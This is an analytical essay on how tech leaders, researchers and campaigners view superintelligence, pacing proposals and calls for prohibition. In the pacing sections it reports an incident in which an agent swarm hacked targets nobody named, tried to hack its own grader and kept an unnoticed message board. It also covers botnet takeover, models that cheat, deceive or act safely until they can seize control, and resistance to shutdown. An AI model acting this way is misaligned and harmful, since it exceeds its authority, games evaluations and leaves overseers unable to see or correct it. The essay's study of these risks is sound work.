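| Andreessen, October 2023 | Falling prices, far more people, settlement of space | A "universal problem solver" that also augments people | Competing companies and their customers | Almost none |
| Altman, June 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s | General superintelligence that speeds its own development | Everyone, without concentration in any person, company or country | Alignment unsolved; whole classes of jobs lost |
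| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Personal empowerment | An assistant that knows its user deeply | Each individual, through Meta's products | "Novel safety concerns" |
| Suleyman, November 2025 | Medicine, clean energy, companions | Expert systems for particular domains, with limited autonomy | Humans keep control; little on ownership | No one can yet guarantee safety |
| Hassabis, 2025 and 2026 | A golden age of science, an end to scarcity | AGI with all the brain's cognitive abilities | Benefits for all, with a standards body testing the models | Misuse, loss of control, a reckless race |

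Zuckerberg focuses on ownership. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* contrasts his plan with that of unnamed rivals who would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". His alternative is an assistant in everyone's glasses that sees what they see and helps them reach their own goals. But Meta would still control the assistant, because it would run the computers, decide what the assistant may do, and continuously see its customers' lives. People would have more control if they could download the model, which Meta used to encourage. Zuckerberg now says the company must be careful about what it releases, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a possible retreat from open models. The caution is reasonable, since a superintelligence that would help anybody with any goal would help some people build weapons,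 but it means that somebody at Meta limits what everyone else can do with the system. Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, a kind of product Meta already runs, because it's so good at keeping people scrolling against their own long-term wishes.

Andreessen trusts markets to spread the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That figure is an average over past technologies, which rivals could usually copy. For workers, he relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. He concludes that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The principle is sound but doesn't guarantee good wages. Suppose an AI does ten times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person, and anyone can rent another copy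 for a dollar an hour. Then nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour to keep books. If the AI were scarce, its owners would save it for more valuable work and leave bookkeeping to people, but it won't be scarce if the promised abundance arrives. Andreessen accepts a welfare system for the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". Altman and Hassabis expect society to need a new economic settlement but leave its design to others.

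Suleyman proposes building systems that are superhuman in one domain and stay under human control, rather than a general superintelligence. By Bostrom's definition, these wouldn't be superintelligences. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met in any lab or government has a reassuring answer to how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he says that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". The plan also suits Microsoft, which could use its restraint as a selling point while entering the race late. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) explains that the company's deal with OpenAI had restricted its own AI work until shortly before.

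Hassabis wishes the whole field had gone in a similar direction. At Stanford he said he would have preferred to build AGI slowly in a shared research center like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. In the meantime, he said, specialized systems like AlphaFold could have been curing diseases. If he is right, most of the abundance argument supports narrow scientific AI, and the case for hurrying toward superintelligence is much weaker. AlphaFold is good evidence for this view, but MAI-DxO is not, because it organizes general-purpose language models into a simulated panel of doctors. The more often general systems turn out to be the best tool for particular sciences, the harder it will be to get the cures without also building general AI.

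### Elon Musk, from warning to building

Musk has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone else in business, and he is now trying to build it. In August 2014, after reading Bostrom's book, he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon" and suggested that governments should oversee it. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly because he worried about Google's control of the technology. In 2017 he told American governors to regulate AI before a disaster, because afterward would be too late. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. The stated reason was a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work, but emails OpenAI later published show he had also wanted to run the company or attach it to Tesla.

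In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. When he launched it that July, he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but since that wasn't realistic, he would try to build it well. He planned to make an AI that was as curious as possible about the universe, on the theory that it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. But an AI could find humanity interesting and still harm it, as people do with laboratory mice.

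Musk continued to acknowledge the danger. In March 2024 he put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10 to 20% and judged the likely benefits to be worth the risk. That August he backed a California AI safety bill that many of his peers opposed. In June 2025 he said he had held back on AI until he realized it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. When he launched the Grok 4 model a month later, he said AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it weren't, he'd at least like to be alive to see it. By November 2025 he was predicting that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. His rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026. In July 2026, he and Altman were both talking about the "singularity", the point at which technology surpasses human abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Musk also praised Hassabis's proposal for a standards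 body that month, and in September he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing.

Musk's opinion of the danger has changed less than his opinion of what one person can do about it. If a superintelligence is coming anyway, a careful builder might do more good than a critic, but only if he really is more careful than the others and doesn't speed them up by joining the race. xAI's record on care is poor. In July 2025, the day before Musk launched Grok 4, the existing version of Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. As for speeding up the others, xAI gave OpenAI and Google another well-funded competitor to worry about, as OpenAI had once given Google.

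### "The takeoff has started"

Musk's reasoning depends on the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Others make it too. Altman opens his essay by saying "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. Zuckerberg says superintelligence is "now in sight". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't. Altman proposes solving alignment first and then spreading superintelligence widely, but he doesn't say what should happen if superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved.

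There are decent reasons to expect that someone will build superintelligence. Models have kept improving for years as companies spent more on them, several companies and at least two countries are trying, and the knowledge is hard to contain. When many people can make a discovery, stopping one of them rarely stops the discovery. These reasons make superintelligence likely if nobody acts together to prevent it, but they don't show that acting together is impossible. Andreessen complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission", so he believes that societies can hold back a very valuable technology for decades. He regrets this, but he would have had no need to write a manifesto if the technology were inevitable. He ends it by quoting the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open.

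Hassabis also insisted at Stanford that "nothing is decided," and he criticized his peers for sounding far too certain. He described the labs as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which all would be better off if all took more care, but any lab that rushes gains an advantage. A builder in that position can honestly say that his own restraint would change little, but he would be wrong to conclude the same about everyone's restraint, because the outcome depends on all their decisions together. Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary. Three weeks later he gave up running Google DeepMind, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

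Yet even Hassabis writes that AGI is "probably only a few short years away" and invites society to decide how to live with it. Altman similarly leaves society to set "broad bounds" on how people use superintelligence. Both offer the public a say in the terms but treat the arrival as settled, although the decision to build it at all would be the hardest to reverse. Altman moved some way from this position in November 2026, when he proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which assumes that people can still choose to stay within them.

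## The case for slowing down without stopping

Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects as much from AI as Altman or Hassabis does. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has a personal reason to hurry, since his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Yet on 12 September 2026 he told his own industry to slow down. He wants companies to practice pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that the people who check and control the models can keep up. Trump thinks this is too much restraint, while people who want to ban superintelligence want far more.

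### How Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* compared the arrival of powerful AI to a rite of passage that humanity might not survive. But he thought stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, was untenable because the method for building it is simple and authoritarian governments would carry on if democracies held back. At most, he hoped export controls on chips would delay those governments and give democracies some room to be careful. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

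By June Amodei wanted binding rules. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and proposed regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. He allowed that AI might one day be more like weaponizable nuclear material than like airplanes, but said "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

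Under the June plan, the government could block a model's release but not control how quickly companies developed the next one, much as an aviation inspector can ground an unsafe airplane but doesn't tell Boeing how quickly to design another. A company might still use a blocked model internally to write code and run experiments for its successor, which is the main danger for someone worried about recursive self-improvement. Three months later, Amodei proposed limiting the speed of development itself.

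In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress, but left open whether or when to use them to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

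The signatories' comments differed somewhat. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that the labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Sutskever agreed the problem was real, but thought pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse." John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained that the signatories were appealing to a government, despite having such senior colleagues, because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

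Many of these people see models before the public does, so their worry deserves some weight. But signing carries little risk when the boss has signed too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and giving up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the danger.

### Two reasons and three steps

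In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

His second reason is an incident at OpenAI. During a test of hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm also tried to hack the program grading it. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI had been training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and that it discovered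 this only after the attack.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same inclinations. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also says milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

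The forecast is the weaker part of this argument. It depends on agents becoming much more capable without becoming better aligned, and it barely covers defenders, who will also have better AI. But OpenAI's failure to notice the message board for months is strong evidence for pacing, regardless of the threat from botnets, because safeguards that rely on people stepping in are only useful if people know that something is happening.

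Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The assessors would report incidents and verify that the company was keeping its promises. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

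The evaluators make the other two steps possible. A company that slows down needs better evidence than press releases that its competitors have slowed down too. The second step also needs the government's help. Amodei says only that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", but the likely obstacle is antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can resemble a cartel.

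Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the chance of a disaster. It would also give the public time to discuss how society should use the technology. He used to ask what anyone would do with the extra time, as opponents of a slowdown often do. When the first prominent open letter called for a pause in 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." The models of 2026 cheat, deceive and cooperate in ways that researchers can examine.

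This is a good answer for the experiments, but he may be too quick to dismiss the value of extra time in 2023. Engineers and diplomats could have started work then on ways to verify an agreement, without a capable model to study. Three years later, in July 2026, the employees complained that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development. It is also uncertain how much researchers can learn about a much smarter system from current ones.

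### Who agreed, and to what

Altman replied the same day, agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk also endorsed the idea, and Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body already allowed for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei says that the White House Accord of 29 September also encouraged steps similar to embedding evaluators.

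The executives agreed most clearly about letting evaluators in, and were much vaguer about how far to slow down. Altman could keep his promise about evaluators and still train models as quickly as before. Evaluators might discourage recklessness, but they don't limit a company's speed unless it has agreed to a limit they can check.

### A speed limit measured in days

Amodei proposed such a limit on 30 November. By then the midterm elections had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that this had improved the prospects for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives five principles for a federal law:

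1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must submit to testing and auditing.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must provide for pacing the frontier of AI.

The speed limit in the fourth principle would be a waiting period after a company finishes a frontier model, during which it couldn't use that model to improve the next one. Without such a rule, a new model can begin work on its successor immediately, before anyone knows how it behaves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but Anthropic has adopted 14. The newspaper interprets the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

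Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every four months. Waiting 14 days would lengthen each cycle by 12% at most, while waiting 90 days could lengthen it by 75%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. To gain a year, Amodei would need 26 waits of 14 days. The shorter wait is more useful for inspection than for slowing development, since evaluators could catch a badly behaved model before it works on the code that trains its successor.

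Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. According to The Straits Times, the company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, paused general release of new ones, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were, but it suggests that the time was useful and that a company known for caution had a lot to fix.

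### A limit on how far ahead AI can get

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covers both. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that there is reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." They want the labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

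Amodei's waiting period would end on a set date, whether or not anyone understood the model by then. Altman and Brockman's limit on ability would last until somebody showed that the safeguards were good enough, which might take a week or ten years. OpenAI's proposal is therefore stricter on paper, but how strict it is in practice depends on how the labs measure ability and who decides when they may go further.

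Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs commit to not going below an agreed perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. During pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text it hasn't seen before, where *p* is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

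Perplexity has advantages as a measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reply from a member of METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic, who points out that perplexity also reflects better algorithms. A limit on computing power would miss these because they let a company get more out of the same chips. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though they would help competitors see where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a marked acceleration in those figures since early 2026.

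Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss curve, and raised three objections.

He first points out that perplexity measures only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

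Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by changing its training in ways that raise the model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could comply with a perplexity limit while being just as capable as its rivals.

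His last objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could no longer improve pretraining, which he considers riskier for alignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also points to Anthropic's concern that labs could spend the waiting time inventing better training methods. When the limit was lifted, they might then make the kind of sudden jump that pacing is supposed to prevent.

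These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that his measure misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues call a simple perplexity limit good but weaker than other pacing proposals, and would accept it as one part of a larger system. Their positions are much closer than the headlines suggested. The milestone is a harder problem. Any limit of this kind needs a number for how well people understand a model, and researchers have none comparable to loss, which they can measure to several decimal places.

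### Who benefits from a slowdown

Many people share Sacks's suspicion that Amodei is seeking regulatory capture through rules that would help Anthropic. Trump expressed his doubt by asking when any industry had ever called for its own ruin.

Perhaps no company has ever called for regulation that would ruin itself, but companies have often called for regulation that would ruin somebody else. In 2009 the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported a law that put tobacco under federal regulators. Its competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because advertising restrictions would protect the brand that already had the most customers. American airlines backed a 1938 law under which a federal board controlled routes and fares, and over the next 40 years the board admitted no new major airline. These cases answer Trump's question well and support Sacks's suspicion.

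Aviation also shows why the kind of regulation matters. Route licenses kept competitors out, while safety certification made flying safer and applied to every airplane maker. Most of what Amodei wants is closer to certification. His June threshold would exempt companies that train smaller models, and the cost of tests and evaluators is minor for any company that can afford a frontier training run. A speed limit would also restrain the leaders first, giving the others a chance to catch up.

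Coordination among the leading companies is harder to trust. Amodei writes that it would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in third place might suspect the leaders of using safety to protect their position. Under such an agreement, a newcomer that reached the frontier could no longer overtake them by moving faster. This is a reason for the government, rather than the leading companies, to set the terms, but it doesn't make coordination wrong.

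Another concern is liability, since a company whose product harmed someone might argue in court that it had done enough by following federal safety rules. Federal rules could also replace tougher state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both advantages. Amodei writes that complying with legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability", and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. This position isn't entirely against Anthropic's interests, because dozens of state laws would burden it less than a start-up with one lawyer. But a company that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits wouldn't give up its best argument for that protection in advance.

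Amodei's record also predates his financial interest, since he was writing about AI risk in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. The case against him rests mostly on what the company has continued to do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic filed a draft for its stock market listing in early June and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, in the same week that the publication reported on his essay about binding regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites reports that the company sees a potential market of more than $30 trillion. *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) remarks that Amodei was "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*", and the listing went ahead in November. Lawfare had earlier advised policymakers to consider Amodei's views with some skepticism, because his company's soaring value might affect his analysis.

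A prospectus is weak evidence of whether executives worry about catastrophe, even if it warns of one or estimates a huge market. A company selling shares describes the largest market it can defend, and it lists every danger it can think of because investors can sue over what it leaves out. The listing itself is more informative, because public shareholders will expect growth and make a long delay harder to defend.

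The companies have made real but small sacrifices so far. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 people to safety work, and let METR publish findings about how quickly its models were improving. OpenAI revealed data that companies normally keep secret. Neither has given up on building a more capable model. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, after falling below their $83 offering price the week before. A single morning's trading has many causes, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would cost the company much.

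Amodei is probably both sincerely worried and keen to keep Anthropic ahead. Either motive would lead him to slow down by a few weeks on his own but ask for rules before slowing down further. It therefore makes more sense to judge the proposals by who would have to obey them and who would check compliance than by his motives.

### Is slower enough?

People who want a halt think Amodei concedes the danger and then asks for too little. If nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than people, building it a year later helps only if researchers solve the problem during that year. A fixed delay doesn't allow for the possibility that they won't. Mowshowitz, who supports many of the proposals, thinks even the best safety standards Anthropic is promoting are "woefully inadequate."

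Mowshowitz criticizes what Amodei calls the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic adopts a good practice that attracts talented people. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of the practice. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in it. He admits there is a tension, since this works best for the leading company, but a company that leads also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's competitors then copy both its safety practices and its rush toward superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the practices are inadequate.

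Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people can't build AI safely.

The first reason seems to count against pacing too, since any delay gives China time. Mowshowitz reports his answer that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on AI chips for this purpose. If he is right, pacing does differ from halting, because a lead allows a limited delay, as Aschenbrenner argued, but not an indefinite stop. But the size of the American lead then limits how long the delay can last, and the safety problem might need much longer. Someone who wants a halt would therefore put the agreement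 with China first, while Amodei treats it as possibly the hardest of his steps to achieve.

The benefits of AI are a weaker reason not to stop. A halt that lasted until researchers solved alignment would only delay the cures Amodei hopes for. He is right that people would die in the meantime, but he has already accepted a similar trade-off by asking for an extra year or two.

Most of the disagreement is about whether careful people can build superintelligence safely. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks that good training, good tools for looking inside models, and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's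 systems, but doubts they will do the same for systems more capable than the people checking them.

Aviation, which Amodei used as a comparison in June, became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed what had gone wrong. This works when an accident destroys one airplane and leaves everyone else free to learn from it. The Hugging Face incident was that kind of accident, and Amodei learned from it. The botnet he fears within a year might not allow this, because people would have to investigate it while it controlled the network they use to communicate. If he is right about that danger, much of the learning has to happen beforehand, and 14 days per model would probably not be enough.

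His promise to stop if safety proves impossible has a similar weakness. Anthropic would give up its business while OpenAI, Google and Meta carried on, which is the situation that led him to ask for coordination. The promise would be worth much more if the other companies made it too and they all agreed beforehand on what evidence would make them stop.

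## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Advocates of prohibition want nobody to build superintelligence until there is good reason to think people can do it safely. Amodei, by contrast, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people can't build AI safely. Most advocates of prohibition don't oppose AI in general, and many want more of it in medicine and science. They don't all have the same reasons. Some expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, while others claim only that nobody knows how to control one. Religious leaders also worry about human dignity, a concern that has little to do with extinction.

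### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies ignored the request, as CyberScoop reported in *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI*.

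That May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published its single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't commit signatories to any particular policy, which probably made it easier for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to sign. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz prefers the Center's statement to the pause letter, which he declined to sign. He complains that opponents have since used the letter to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as if they all wanted to halt everything at once.

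The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". The institute's earlier pause letter would have stopped the labs immediately and expired after six months, regardless of what anyone had learned. The ban proposed in 2025 would leave existing models alone but have no end date. Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, points out that its loudest critics don't expect superintelligence for years, so by their own forecast a sensible version of the ban would restrict almost nothing until then.

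Prominent signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Others included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, retired admiral Mike Mullen, former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who are from opposite sides of US politics. The main list is in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), which announces the October launch although its page is dated 27 March 2026. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are not among the prominent names the institute announced.

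Signature counts vary widely, mostly because people kept signing. CyberScoop reported more than 700 at the launch and Fortune (2025) more than 1,000, but by that evening the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000. The institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, rounds the figure up in its headline but gives "almost 65,000" in the text. Later totals are harder to reconcile. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of its open letters, in a version from March 2026 or later, showed 134,015. One counter may have been out of date, or the two may treat partner petitions differently.

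### What the ban would cover

Critics object that nobody can ban something without defining it. The institute has published two different definitions. The statement's page defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...", while Hardin's press release requires only that it outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at 60 out of 100 cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

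Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had settled what "child" and "labor" meant, and lawmakers filled in the details afterward. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, answered that child labor laws are much easier to implement. Both have a point. A vague aim can still be a good one, but a ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, whereas an inspector can see a child at work. A law that forbade only the finished superintelligence would come too late, so a workable ban has to forbid some earlier step, which would also rule out some systems that would have turned out harmless.

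The condition of "broad scientific consensus" is also vague. The signatories don't say which scientists count, how many must agree, or what evidence should persuade them. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to ban AI forever. Russell says in the press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Scientists sometimes reach a recognizable consensus without a formal vote, as they have on the causes of climate change, but in that case they had decades of measurements of an existing climate. They would have to agree about a superintelligence before anyone had built it. They would also have to agree about its developers, since careless developers could make even a safe design dangerous. Mowshowitz doubts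 that anyone could ever prove such a system safe, and would accept a very low risk.

"Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress, and it isn't clear whether people outside the United States get a say. A company could also spend money to win public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing at OpenAI that it had to persuade the public to support AGI or people would be angry and "not let us build it". Still, the condition matters because superintelligence would stay illegal if most people didn't want it, even if every scientist thought it was safe.

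### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Nate Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. They accept that a safe superintelligence may be possible in principle, but they think nobody is close to knowing how to make one.

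Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers don't write a model's goals into it. They set up a process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, until the model does well in training, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals it ended up with. A system can pick up drives that work well in training but lead to different behavior later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and sex. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Companies also want models that keep working at a hard task when something gets in the way, so they select for systems that pursue goals persistently.

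The next step in the argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. Even if it didn't hate anyone, a superintelligence whose goals didn't include human survival would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival, and it would have a use for the land and energy they depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say exactly how it would win, but they don't think they have to, because someone playing the best chess program can predict that they will lose without knowing what moves it will make.

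Finally, they argue that people would get only one try, because the first real disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that could.

The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because developers can study a model, correct it, and train it on examples of the behavior they want. Evolution had no way to inspect brains or to anticipate contraception and adjust for it. Current models also interpret what people mean far better than many early writers on AI risk expected, but interpreting an instruction correctly doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI could still shut them down afterward.

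The argument depends on the claim that developers will get only one try. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, they may get many survivable warnings, and weaker AIs that they trust could help monitor stronger ones. If the dangerous abilities arrive together, or a system behaves well until it can take control, there may be no warnings. Nobody has good evidence about which of these would happen.

A person can reject the book's near-certainty and still accept its policy. Someone might give an 80% chance to each of four steps: an AI has goals nobody chose, it has a motive to take control, it succeeds, and humanity gets no second try. If the steps are independent, the chance of disaster is about 41%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable,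 since governments routinely take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### The problem of control

Hinton, Bengio and Russell make the more modest claim that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. All three have also suggested what a solution might look like.

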